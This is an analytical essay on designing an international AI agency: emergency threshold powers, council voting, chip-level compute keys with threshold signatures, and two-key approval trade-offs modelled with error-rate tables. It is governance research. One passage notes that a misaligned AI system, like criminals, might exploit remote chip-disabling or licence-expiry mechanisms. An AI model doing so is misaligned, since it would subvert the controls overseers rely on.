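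Suppose the agency's evaluators discover a training method that produces a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, the Director-General could lower the training limit the same day if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, a board of 15 states, had approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. A majority of those present and voting could keep the change, and a tie would end it.

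This resembles the contingent delegation that Aghion and Tirole describe, except that here the subordinate's decision lapses if the superior does nothing. It suits a real emergency, since governments would have a month to study the evidence while the stricter rule was already in force. States would also have much less to fear from the Director-General's decision, because a mistake would set them back only weeks.

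He could also change how large a group of chips must be to need monitoring, and which research is restricted. If he lowered the monitoring limit to seven H100s, an ordinary server with eight would immediately need monitoring. He could also forbid scientists to continue work that had been legal the day before, so his power would extend to people who never use a large data centre.

The Director-General could change the limit for a month, but he would have no compute key and could not stop a run himself. Each government promises to prevent forbidden development on its own territory. A company that carried on after the limit changed would break the rules, but its own government would have to stop the run.

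*Article III* leaves some gaps that a Director-General or council could exploit. It doesn't forbid the Director-General to issue the same change again on the 31st day. It also doesn't stop him from loosening rules, although he would struggle to explain why keeping a strict rule posed a security risk. It has no counterpart to the IAEA's ban on staff taking instructions from governments, so a powerful state could tell one of its nationals in the agency what to recommend without violating *Article III*.

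The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him. Both decisions need a two-thirds vote, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part, so it is easier to let his emergency change lapse than to remove him for making it. That seems right, since he would give fewer warnings if he expected to lose his job over every unpopular one. But six members could also block a successor, and *Article III* has no fallback if they do, which is similar to the gap that stopped the WTO's appeals system from working.

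Staff would also influence permanent changes. *Article XIII* of *If Anyone Builds It* has ISIA officials test models and use the results to decide whether thresholds need revising. The agency would choose the methods, and it "may provide a summary" of the results to governments. If the council saw only summaries, the evaluators who wrote them would have much of the real authority over thresholds that the council formally controlled.

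### Five permanent seats and no veto

The permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would each have a designated seat on the ISIA's council. All the parties would elect the other ten members, spread fairly among regions, for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and no veto. Eight elected members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members voted no. With only a quorum of ten present, six votes would be enough.

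The drafters chose the five because they were also the original nuclear powers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would probably have failed without their support. This choice avoids the IAEA's quarrel over which states are "most advanced". In their notes, the drafters wrongly say that the NPT created the Board of Governors. They also cite the "most advanced" formula as a precedent for elected seats, but the IAEA uses it to fill designated ones. Choosing the five would give Russia a lasting seat that it could hardly win on chips, data centres or models, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to stand for election. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would have no seat. If Anyone Builds It suggests inspecting Taiwan under an arrangement like the one it already has with the IAEA and the United States, so Taiwan would accept the rules without a vote on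 them.

The agency's organs take their names from those of the OPCW, but its challenge inspections would work differently. No government is publicly known to have requested an OPCW challenge inspection, partly because it would have to accuse another state openly. Under *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, the council could act on a government's request or on analysis from the agency's own Information Consolidation division, so staff could bring a case that no government wanted to bring. Whistleblowers could report to the agency in confidence, and member states would have to offer them and their families asylum.

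Under the ISIA draft, inspectors would still need the approval of a majority of the council before an inspection. At the OPCW, an inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, which would be 12 members on the ISIA's council of 15. Because the draft reverses that default, governments that stayed out of a dispute would make it easier for the suspected state to avoid inspection. The draft solves the problem of who makes the accusation but gives up the OPCW's protection against a hesitant board.

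If inspectors found a violation, the council could recommend remedies, including sanctions. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI*, the council is expected to be able to take these recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as the OPCW's council can. The five permanent members have no veto at the ISIA but would have one in the Security Council.

### Inspectors who represent their governments

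Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It has the same aim and some of the same wording as the ISIA draft. Scher and colleagues treat their numerical thresholds as guesses and think the final treaty might omit such details. They point out that the NPT left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. If AI negotiators did the same, staff would help write the rules that bound each state.

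The people doing this work might not be independent, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the body in the 2025 agreement as a technical one "staffed by representatives from certain signatory countries". Staff who represent their countries are not an independent secretariat like the IAEA's. A team of American and Chinese inspectors might still work well, since each side would trust its own people and watch the other's, but a country with nobody on the team would have less reason to believe the team's reports.

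Scher takes no position on how to design the body, which he considers mainly a political question. He does suggest that an international judge, rather than the staff or the board, decide whether to grant inspectors a warrant to search a property or a computer. The country where the search would take place would have to consent to that judge's appointment. A judge could protect a suspected researcher from a hostile majority of states as well as from overeager inspectors. But a government that was hiding a project could refuse to agree on any judge, so the treaty would have to ensure that judges were appointed before any suspicion arose.

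### Why great powers would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie expect the United States or China to reject a council that could outvote it, at least on the rules inside its own chips. Under their plan, every approver must sign any new ruleset. They want the approvers to be a few major states or blocs, and suggest that smaller states could share a key as one bloc.

They limit the number of approvers because all of them have to agree. The rules can only be as strict as the approver least worried about AI will accept, and a larger group is more likely to include one that worries very little. A larger group also takes longer to reach agreement, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

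Under a k-of-n rule, a majority or supermajority could approve new rules over the objections of the rest. Some states could have more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a large multinational company might negotiate a vote. They object that the other voters could combine against one state and slow down the chips it uses most until it shared its technology. Each major state would therefore insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself.

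If several powers each get a veto, the k-of-n rule comes close to requiring unanimity. Suppose there are 100 votes and new rules need 67. Blocking them takes 34 votes, so at most two states can each have a veto. If five major states each have 11 votes and smaller states share the remaining 45, each of the five can block alone only if new rules need at least 90 votes.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stopping a state from using AI to dominate the others is a good reason to let them outvote it. Governments might agree to such a rule if none could tell which of them would be outvoted. But the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, can already guess that the rule would be aimed at them.

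A guaranteed minimum of computing could make it easier for states to accept being outvoted. When a chip's rules expired, it would return to a baseline ruleset that still allowed small computations and models already known to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if its hospitals and banks could keep using their existing models.

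### Who can keep the old rules running?

Requiring every approver to sign creates a second problem when rulesets expire. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset, all the chips lock down, so an approver could demand concessions as the deadline approaches. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would have the most to gain, because it could refuse to sign and keep using its chips while its rivals' chips locked down.

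Aarne and Petrie address this by letting some of the approvers keep the existing rules in force for longer. The number of signatures needed for an extension matters a great deal, as the next table shows for five approvers.

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who must refuse to cause a lockdown | Approvers who could secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

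If one signature is enough, no approver can extract concessions by refusing to sign, but any approver can cheat. Its government could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority of three signatures makes both abuses harder. But if there are only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could threaten the third with a lockdown.

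Chips could reduce the cheating by proving to outsiders which rules they were running, but a government might claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

None of these signatories owes a duty to the organization as a whole. Staff have a role much earlier, at the factory. An international body would oversee the manufacture of the guarantee processors, and its staff might work alongside one observer from each major bloc. The factory's machines could be locked to a single chip design until a representative of the body authorized another. Those overseeing production would also test a random sample of finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices,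 testing one in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

The factory official's authorization could be as valuable as an approver's key, because someone who can change the design can also change which public keys the chips trust, and so who the approvers are. Aarne and Petrie don't settle whether the overseers would be independent staff, representatives of states, or both.

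### Would states be safer without a joint key?

Despite this work on signatures, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement without a joint key would probably be more stable. Chips would prove their owners were following the rules but would not enforce the rules. If one state cheated, the others could retaliate or abandon the agreement.

Their argument uses a simple model of two rivals. Each values continued cooperation at 1 and victory in an AI race at U, which is more than 1. If the agreement collapses, a catastrophe follows with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the state that cheated first wins with probability w. Defeat and catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

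U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep to the agreement unless cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If victory is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

A joint key affects w, the cheat's chance of winning. When the chips only verify, a state that catches its rival cheating can lift its own limits at once, so the cheat gains little. When the chips enforce a ruleset, the cheat may escape the limits while its rival's chips are still bound by them, and it can veto any new ruleset that would free those chips. If victory is worth 2, a rise in w from 50% to 60% would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

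The model is crude, and Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would rather lose to other humans than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the formula suggests. Verification alone also leaves a lot of unrestricted computing available for a sudden race if the agreement fails. Still, their point about the veto is persuasive, because a state that cheats would use the same veto that reassures other states when they join.

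An agreement based on verification would return roughly to the IAEA's division of work, with chips helping the inspectors to establish the facts.

### Does the IAEA model carry over?

An "IAEA for AI" became a popular idea in 2023, when its supporters included the UN Secretary-General and the Pope. Belfield answers three common objections. Critics said that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but don't agree about AI, that AI is software, which inspectors can't count the way they count uranium, and that the IAEA had failed.

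On agreement, Belfield replied in 2024 that the main governments already saw advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models would supply evidence where they still disagreed. This answer is incomplete, because governments can accept the same test result and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. It is also easy to exaggerate how much governments agreed on nuclear matters in 1957, since the founders of the IAEA couldn't even agree on who should sit on its board.

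He argues that although a finished model is software, training it takes a great deal of physical equipment and power. By 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of processors and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

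Inspectors could therefore find a frontier data centre fairly easily, but they might miss the research that makes the next model cheaper to train. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, which is under half of what the ISIA would leave unmonitored. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to be sure. An agency could watch for those larger tests, but some important ideas might spread without first passing through a large data centre.

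Belfield rejects the claim that the IAEA failed, pointing to its success in building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes a more interesting objection because he supports an IAEA for AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written while Iran was being bombed, he writes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, yet those findings had not prevented the war. Iran's government disputes them more than he allows, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. Governments may still have a reason to fight even after credible staff have settled many questions of fact.

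Brundage also sees a "last mile" that inspectors struggle to cover. Nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could track the ten largest data centres but would find it much harder to track the top thousand. It might not notice if a company switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research.

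Brundage worries most about time. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. A dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even minutes, though he grants that the most dangerous activities might still take months. The ISIA's council would spend its first 24 hours looking for consensus. A board could manage if the change took months, but only staff or automatic rules could act in time if it took hours or minutes. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors will help in those faster cases.

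### Who would withhold the chips?

Belfield would strengthen his agency with a second treaty, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large numbers of the best chips to any country that did not follow the agency's standards. New chips soon make older ones uncompetitive, so a country that lost access would fall behind within a few years. Cutting off exports would be too slow to stop a training run, but the threat of it would give most governments a strong reason to let auditors in.

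Only a few states would enforce the ban, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chipmaking. Belfield doesn't say whether auditors or member states would formally decide that a country had broken the standards. At the IAEA, the same ambiguity let ElBaradei choose "breaches" over "non-compliance" in 2003, and Iran built a legal defence on it. Governments would press the auditors even harder over which word to use, because chip exports would depend on it.

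Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China is angry about export controls and the West fears espionage. Such an agency would be easier to found, and China could in principle gain access to chips by meeting its standards. But Chinese officials would not have helped choose its head or write its rules, so they would probably see its auditors as agents of the states withholding the chips. The agency would therefore be poorly suited to holding a compute key meant to control chips in China.

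Belfield compares his plan with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Trager's organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Under Trager's plan, international staff would mostly check the work of national regulators, so no foreign official would need to see a company's secrets. But the staff would then depend on each government to police its own leading companies.

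### Independent experts and the UN

Experts independent of both an agency's staff and its member states could also set thresholds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" and an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise the limit on training. They suggest tying revisions to performance. For example, the panel could halve the limit if developers reached a given score with half the computing they had needed before. States could agree on the formula once and let experts apply it, which would give governments less room to raise the limit when their own companies reached it. The plan includes chips that need a licence to work, but Al Ramiah and colleagues do not say in their summary who would issue the licences.

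The United Nations now has two bodies that could do part of this work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states meet. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes that states negotiate a binding agreement in the Dialogue. It would cover only extreme dangers from models that are far more capable than earlier ones and whose training exceeds a threshold somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. The panel would review this threshold at fixed intervals. Stauffacher doesn't say whether governments would have to accept the panel's number or who would hold a compute key.

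Stauffacher published his plan in July 2026, the same month his foundation and three other organizations launched a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva. The compact calls for a global agreement to address loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The four organizations are not governments, so they can recommend a treaty but can't commit anyone to it.

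He thinks most governments will refuse a binding agreement unless it also gives them access to AI. He cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives in 2024. Many of their governments feel they got too little of the peaceful nuclear technology that the NPT promised them in return for accepting limits. He proposes shared regional computing centres and publicly funded open models, and warns that a promise of access has to come early and with money.

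Events in 2026 have also made it more dangerous to declare data centres. Stauffacher reports that attacks in June hit large data centres in the Gulf because one side's military was using their computing power. Banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. An AI agency would need a list of such sites, and Iran already cites the threat of attack as its reason for keeping nuclear inspectors out. Governments asked to join would want to know who could read the list, and whether any of those people worked for a state that might bomb the sites.

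## What changes when both bodies must turn a key?

A two-key rule approves fewer dangerous training runs than either the staff or the board would alone, but it also refuses more safe ones. The economists Sah and Stiglitz analyzed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) for any organization whose reviewers sometimes make mistakes. They compared a "hierarchy", where a project needs approval from two offices in turn, with a "polyarchy", where two firms review it separately and either can go ahead. If each reviewer approves a given kind of project with probability p, both approve it with probability p², and at least one does with probability p(2 − p), a formula that also appears in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer projects than a polyarchy, both good and bad.

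The same method works for two reviewers with different error rates. Suppose the staff wrongly approve 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, while the board wrongly approves 20% and wrongly refuses 30%. Suppose also, for now, that the two bodies make their mistakes independently. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Who must approve | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
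|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10% | 10% |
| Board | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 2% | 37% |
| Either | 28% | 3% |

The board is worse than the staff at both tasks here, but it still stops four out of five of the dangerous runs that the staff let through. A weaker reviewer is useful as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the stronger one. However, the two-key rule would also turn away more than a third of the companies whose runs were safe.

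### When the two bodies disagree

Requiring both approvals and accepting either one give different results only when the bodies disagree. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between the rules depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. To apply their test, suppose the agency gets 2,000 applications over several years, 100 of them for dangerous runs.

| Staff | Board | Dangerous runs | Safe runs | Safe runs for each dangerous one |
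|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 2 | 1,197 | 599 |
| Approve | Refuse | 8 | 513 | 64 |
| Refuse | Approve | 18 | 133 | 7 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 72 | 57 | 0.8 |

If the staff already hold a key, giving the board another one means refusing 513 more safe runs to stop 8 more dangerous ones, or about 64 safe runs for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous run does more than 64 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. People who worry about engineered pandemics would easily accept that trade-off. For a run whose worst likely result is a better tool for fraud, the staff's approval alone might be enough. If the ratio of harms were above about 600, the agency should refuse even the runs that both bodies approved, which is roughly the position of people who want a complete ban.

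Sah and Stiglitz assume that no reviewer sees the same project twice, but a company could change a few details and apply again. If each review were independent, a company that applied five times with a dangerous run would win approval 41% of the time if the staff decided alone, but just under 10% of the time if both bodies had to approve. A company with a safe run would be rejected three times in a row only about 5% of the time under the two-key rule, though it might lose a year reapplying. In practice, reviewers remember earlier applications and would probably repeat some of their mistakes.

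The two-key rule would hurt unusual projects most. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that reviewers are especially likely to reject a good idea when it is unfamiliar, and that an organization in which every department has a veto may reject too many such ideas. He points out that Xerox saw a market for photocopying that almost every major office equipment company missed. Suppose the staff refused 30% of safe runs that used an unfamiliar method and the board, deciding independently, refused 60%. The two-key rule would then refuse 72% of them, perhaps including new ways of making models safer. Sah adds that inventors propose fewer such projects when they expect rejection, so the agency's records would understate the loss.

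### What happens if the board follows the staff?

A board that copies the staff's answer catches none of their mistakes. Using the same error rates as before, the next table shows how the two-key rule performs if the governors copy the staff on some files and judge the rest independently.

| Files on which the board copies the staff | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 37% |
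| Half | 6% | 23.5% |
| Nine in ten | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the board always follows the staff, the outcome is the same as if the staff had the only key, except that every company must also wait for the board's signature. The board would be tempted to copy the staff's decisions because the staff would send it 1,720 of the 2,000 applications, and few governments could study that many.

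Even governors who read every file carefully will share some of the staff's errors if both rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in half of the staff's wrong approvals, the company had faked a test so well that nobody could tell from the file. The board would approve those runs too. Even if all their other errors were independent, almost 6% of dangerous runs would get both approvals, instead of 2%, and adding more readers of the same file could not bring the figure below 5%. Sah describes an engineering theorem that unreliable components can make a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them. He adds that people who share information can also pass on their mistakes.

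The remedy is to give the board its own evidence. It could have a second laboratory test a random sample of models, or ask a few governments to run their own evaluations before seeing the staff's verdict. This is hard to do while protecting company secrets. If the staff see the whole file and 35 governments see only a summary, the secrets are safer but the governments depend on the people they are supposed to check. Sastry and colleagues mention a possible way around this, the "zero-knowledge" proof, which lets a company prove a claim about a run without revealing the details behind it. For example, a company might prove that a run stayed below a limit without disclosing its training method to any government. They think the idea needs more research. It would also be harder to apply to a judgment such as whether a model is likely to deceive people.

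Two keys can also make each holder less careful. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an office in a hierarchy sets a lower standard for approval than a competing firm would, because another office will check whatever it approves. The lower standard makes sense in the model because it keeps some good projects from being rejected. In a real agency, though, the staff might approve a doubtful run and leave the difficult refusal to the governors, who might assume that the staff had already been strict. If both bodies doubled their rates of wrong approval, the two-key rule would let through 8% of dangerous runs, nearly as many as careful staff would let through alone.

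### Two keys to run, one to stop

If both bodies must approve a run, either can veto it. Sah and Stiglitz show that the same is true of any system that requires two acceptances. A negotiator who asks for joint approval is therefore asking for the same rule as one who asks for a separate right of veto.

The equivalence holds only if each body gives an answer. Suppose the board fails to answer one application in ten before the deadline. If the chips need its signature to run, the agency stops 43% of safe runs. If the chips run unless a body sends a stop order, the agency stops only 34% of safe runs, but it lets through 2.8% of dangerous runs, compared with 1.8% when signatures are required. A stop order also has to reach the chip, and the owner might be able to prevent that by disconnecting the chip. A chip that needs a signature can't run without one even when disconnected, which is a good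 reason to require signatures.

If an operating licence expires, failing to renew it halts the compute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Suppose licences also lasted a month, and each body independently missed 1% of its deadlines because of a holiday, a budget dispute or a broken signing machine. If every renewal needed both signatures, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be 21%, even if neither body wanted a halt. With quarterly renewals, the chance would be about 8%. If either body could renew the licence alone, it would be about 0.1% even with monthly renewals.

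An attacker could also exploit the expiry date. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might misuse a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. If licences expire, an attacker could disable chips without stealing a key, by preventing either body from signing a renewal until the licences run out.

Requiring both bodies to sign makes chips easy to switch off if the signatures renew a licence, because either body can refuse, and hard to switch off if the signatures cancel one. Aarne and Petrie see a case for letting any approver block AI development, because its consequences could affect everyone. They think this would be most practical if chips used for research were separate from those running finished models in critical systems. An agency could then require two keys for a new training run but only one to keep a hospital's chips working.

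### How to build the combined key

Suppose five senior staff officers share the secretariat's key, and any three can sign with it. The 35 states on the board share another key, and any 24 can sign with it. The chip stores only two public keys, one for each body, and will not start a large run without a valid signature from both.

A standard way to share a key is to hide it in a curve. For the staff, the key could be the number c in the equation y = ax² + bx + c, and each officer would get one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore c. Two points reveal nothing about c, because for every possible value of c there is a curve that passes through both. The states' curve would need powers of x up to 23, so that 24 points would determine it. Officers or states can each use their own point to produce part of a signature, then combine the parts without ever putting the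 whole key together.

The company's run would start like this:

1. The staff write a permit that names the job, the chips, the maximum amount of computing and an expiry date.
2. Three officers sign it.
3. The board considers the same permit, and 24 states sign it.
4. Each chip checks that both signatures belong to this permit, that the job matches and that the permit hasn't expired.

If the board signed a version with a different limit, the chip would refuse to start.

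The chip has to count staff and states separately. A single k-of-n rule for all 40 shares would be simpler, but it would remove the staff's check. If any 27 of the 40 could sign, 27 states could start a run without any officer.

Elections to the board create another problem. When a state leaves the board, the holders can issue new shares, including one for its successor, without changing the public key in the chips. But the old shares would still work with each other. On a board like the IAEA's, the 13 designated members and 11 former elected members could make up the required 24 if they had all kept their old shares. The shares would therefore have to stay inside devices that reliably erase them.

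Governments might also distrust the part of the chip that checks the signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design and make a security processor, with every instruction passing through both. If their results differed, the device would lock down. This is a two-key rule in hardware, and it has the same weakness, since either bloc could stop the device with a deliberate fault. Duplication would add to the cost, but they hope the plan would still be viable if security rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The blocs would still need an outer case that they both trusted, or one case inside another.

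### How many states should have to sign?

If 24 of the 35 states must sign, any 12 can block a run by doing nothing. On a board like the IAEA's, which has 13 designated and 22 elected members, either group could block any run on its own. To approve one, the designated members would need 11 elected members to join them, and the elected members would need two designated members.

Raising the number of signatures has the same kind of effect as adding a second key. As *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) explains, a larger required consensus means fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. Sah gives a formula for the best number of signatures when n members make their errors independently. It is the smallest whole number greater than

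K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t / r).

Suppose each governor has the error rates that the whole board had in the earlier example, approving 70% of safe runs and 20% of dangerous ones. Then t, the ratio of these approval rates, is 3.5. Each governor refuses 30% of safe runs and 80% of dangerous ones, so r, the same ratio for refusals, is 0.375. The last quantity, β, is the total harm if everybody's runs went ahead, divided by the total benefit. If 5% of runs are dangerous and each does 1,000 times as much harm as a safe run does good, β is about 53.

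With 35 governors, K is 17.1, so the best rule is 18 signatures, a simple majority. Requiring 24 would be best only if a dangerous run did at least about half a billion times as much harm as a safe run did good. When 35 governors judge independently, the majority is rarely wrong, so requiring more signatures mostly blocks safe runs.

But governments don't judge independently. If the 35 voted as five equal blocs, n would be 5, K would be 3.97, and the best rule would require four of the five blocs, or 28 states. The case for requiring two-thirds therefore depends on how closely governments follow one another, or on the need to protect a state from a hostile majority, which the formula leaves out. Depending on what the signatures do, though, the higher threshold may leave a state less protected.

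### The Iran vote with keys

The IAEA board's vote to report Iran in September 2026 shows how this could happen. The 23 votes in favour were more than enough under the IAEA's rule, but one short of two-thirds of all 35 members. Russia and China opposed the resolution, so a great-power veto would also have defeated it. Iran's mission complained that the board had acted "nonconsensually", according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If the board had needed consensus, Niger could have blocked the resolution alone.

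The 12 members who didn't vote yes would have been exactly enough to block action under a 24-key rule. One of them did not vote because it was in arrears, according to the Associated Press. If that state had paid its bills and voted yes, the resolution would have met the two-thirds threshold.

Suppose the same governments were deciding whether to switch off a country's AI chips. The 23 want to switch them off, and the other 12 are willing to let them run. The result depends on whether the states sign to cancel the licence or to renew it.

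| Rule for the states' key | Signatures cancel the licence | Signatures renew the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any 18 of 35 | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| Any 24 of 35 | Chips keep running | Chips stop |
| 24 of 35, including all five great powers | Chips keep running | Chips stop |
| Any one great power | Chips stop | Chips keep running |

Under the 24-key rule, the 23 governments that want to cancel the licence are one signature short. If the licence instead needs 24 signatures to be renewed, 12 refusals are enough to let it lapse, so the 23 have 11 votes to spare. A supermajority therefore protects the accused country only if its chips run by default. If the chips need renewals, 12 governments can switch them off even when the other 23 want to leave the country alone.

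The effect of a great-power veto depends even more on whether signatures are needed to cancel licences or to renew them. If they are needed to cancel, Russia or China can protect an ally by refusing to sign. If they are needed to renew, each of the five powers can switch off any country's chips, including those of the other four. Aarne and Petrie's rule for operating licences, which requires only one major state's signature, avoids this problem, but it would make it almost impossible to switch off a cheat's chips if a major state backed the cheat.

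A staff key would strengthen these effects. It would give a country another chance to avoid cancellation, but it would also require another signature for renewal.

### Four designs compared

In a fourth design, a run can go ahead unless the staff halt it. A halt lasts a few days and then lapses unless the states confirm it. The next table compares this design with control by staff alone, control by states alone and the two-key rule. It uses the error rates given at the beginning, and requires three of five officers for the staff's signature and 24 of 35 states for the board's. It treats the board's error rates as fixed, although in practice they would depend on how many states must agree.

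| Design | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs stopped | Who must be captured to get a dangerous run through | Who must be captured to stop a state's runs for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 10% | 10% | 3 officers | 3 officers |
| States only | 20% | 30% | 24 states | 12 states |
| Both must approve | 2% | 37% | 3 officers and 24 states | 3 officers or 12 states |
| Staff halt, states confirm | 10% at first, 28% in the end | 10% at first, 3% in the end | 3 officers or 12 states | 3 officers and 24 states |

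Under the temporary halt, the staff would quickly stop 90 out of 100 dangerous runs. The board would wrongly refuse to confirm 18 of those halts, so 28 runs would go ahead in the end. The same number would go ahead if either body could approve a run alone, but the halt gives people time to look for more evidence. That might well improve the board's judgment, in which case 28 is too high. The staff would also need to spot the danger early enough to halt the run before it finished.

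The two-key rule is the best of the four at stopping dangerous runs, and the hardest to capture for someone who wants to start one. For the same reason, it is the easiest to deadlock. Three officers or 12 states can stop everything, and they don't have to agree with each other or even have a reason. Sastry and colleagues warn that well-meant vetoes have often blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve. The two-key rule would do the same if a deadlock kept the agency from approving a run to test a new safety method.

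A states-only board can deadlock too, but the staff can't make the deadlock worse. Staff alone are the least likely to deadlock, since three of five officers who work in the same building can usually agree. If the board is divided over a temporary halt, the run resumes when the deadline passes, which is convenient for the company but dangerous if the staff were right. Lowering the number of states needed to confirm a halt from 24 to 18 would help. The 23 governments that voted against Iran could then have confirmed a halt, but they would have been one short of 24.

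The last two columns show the number of people and governments, but not how hard it is to win them over. Keeping a government out of a dispute is much easier than getting its open support, so the two-key rule is weaker against deliberate obstruction than one would think from the figure of 12.

The designs also differ in how easily a group of states could put pressure on one country. Under the two-key rule, 12 governments could leave all of that country's applications unsigned until it made a concession on trade or shared its technology, without accusing it of anything. Under the temporary halt, they would need the staff to act first and 24 governments to sign the decision. Three captured officers could still delay a company, possibly for months, by halting its run again each time a halt lapsed. The treaty could prevent that by allowing the staff only one halt per run unless they had new evidence,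 and having someone outside the secretariat decide whether the evidence was new.
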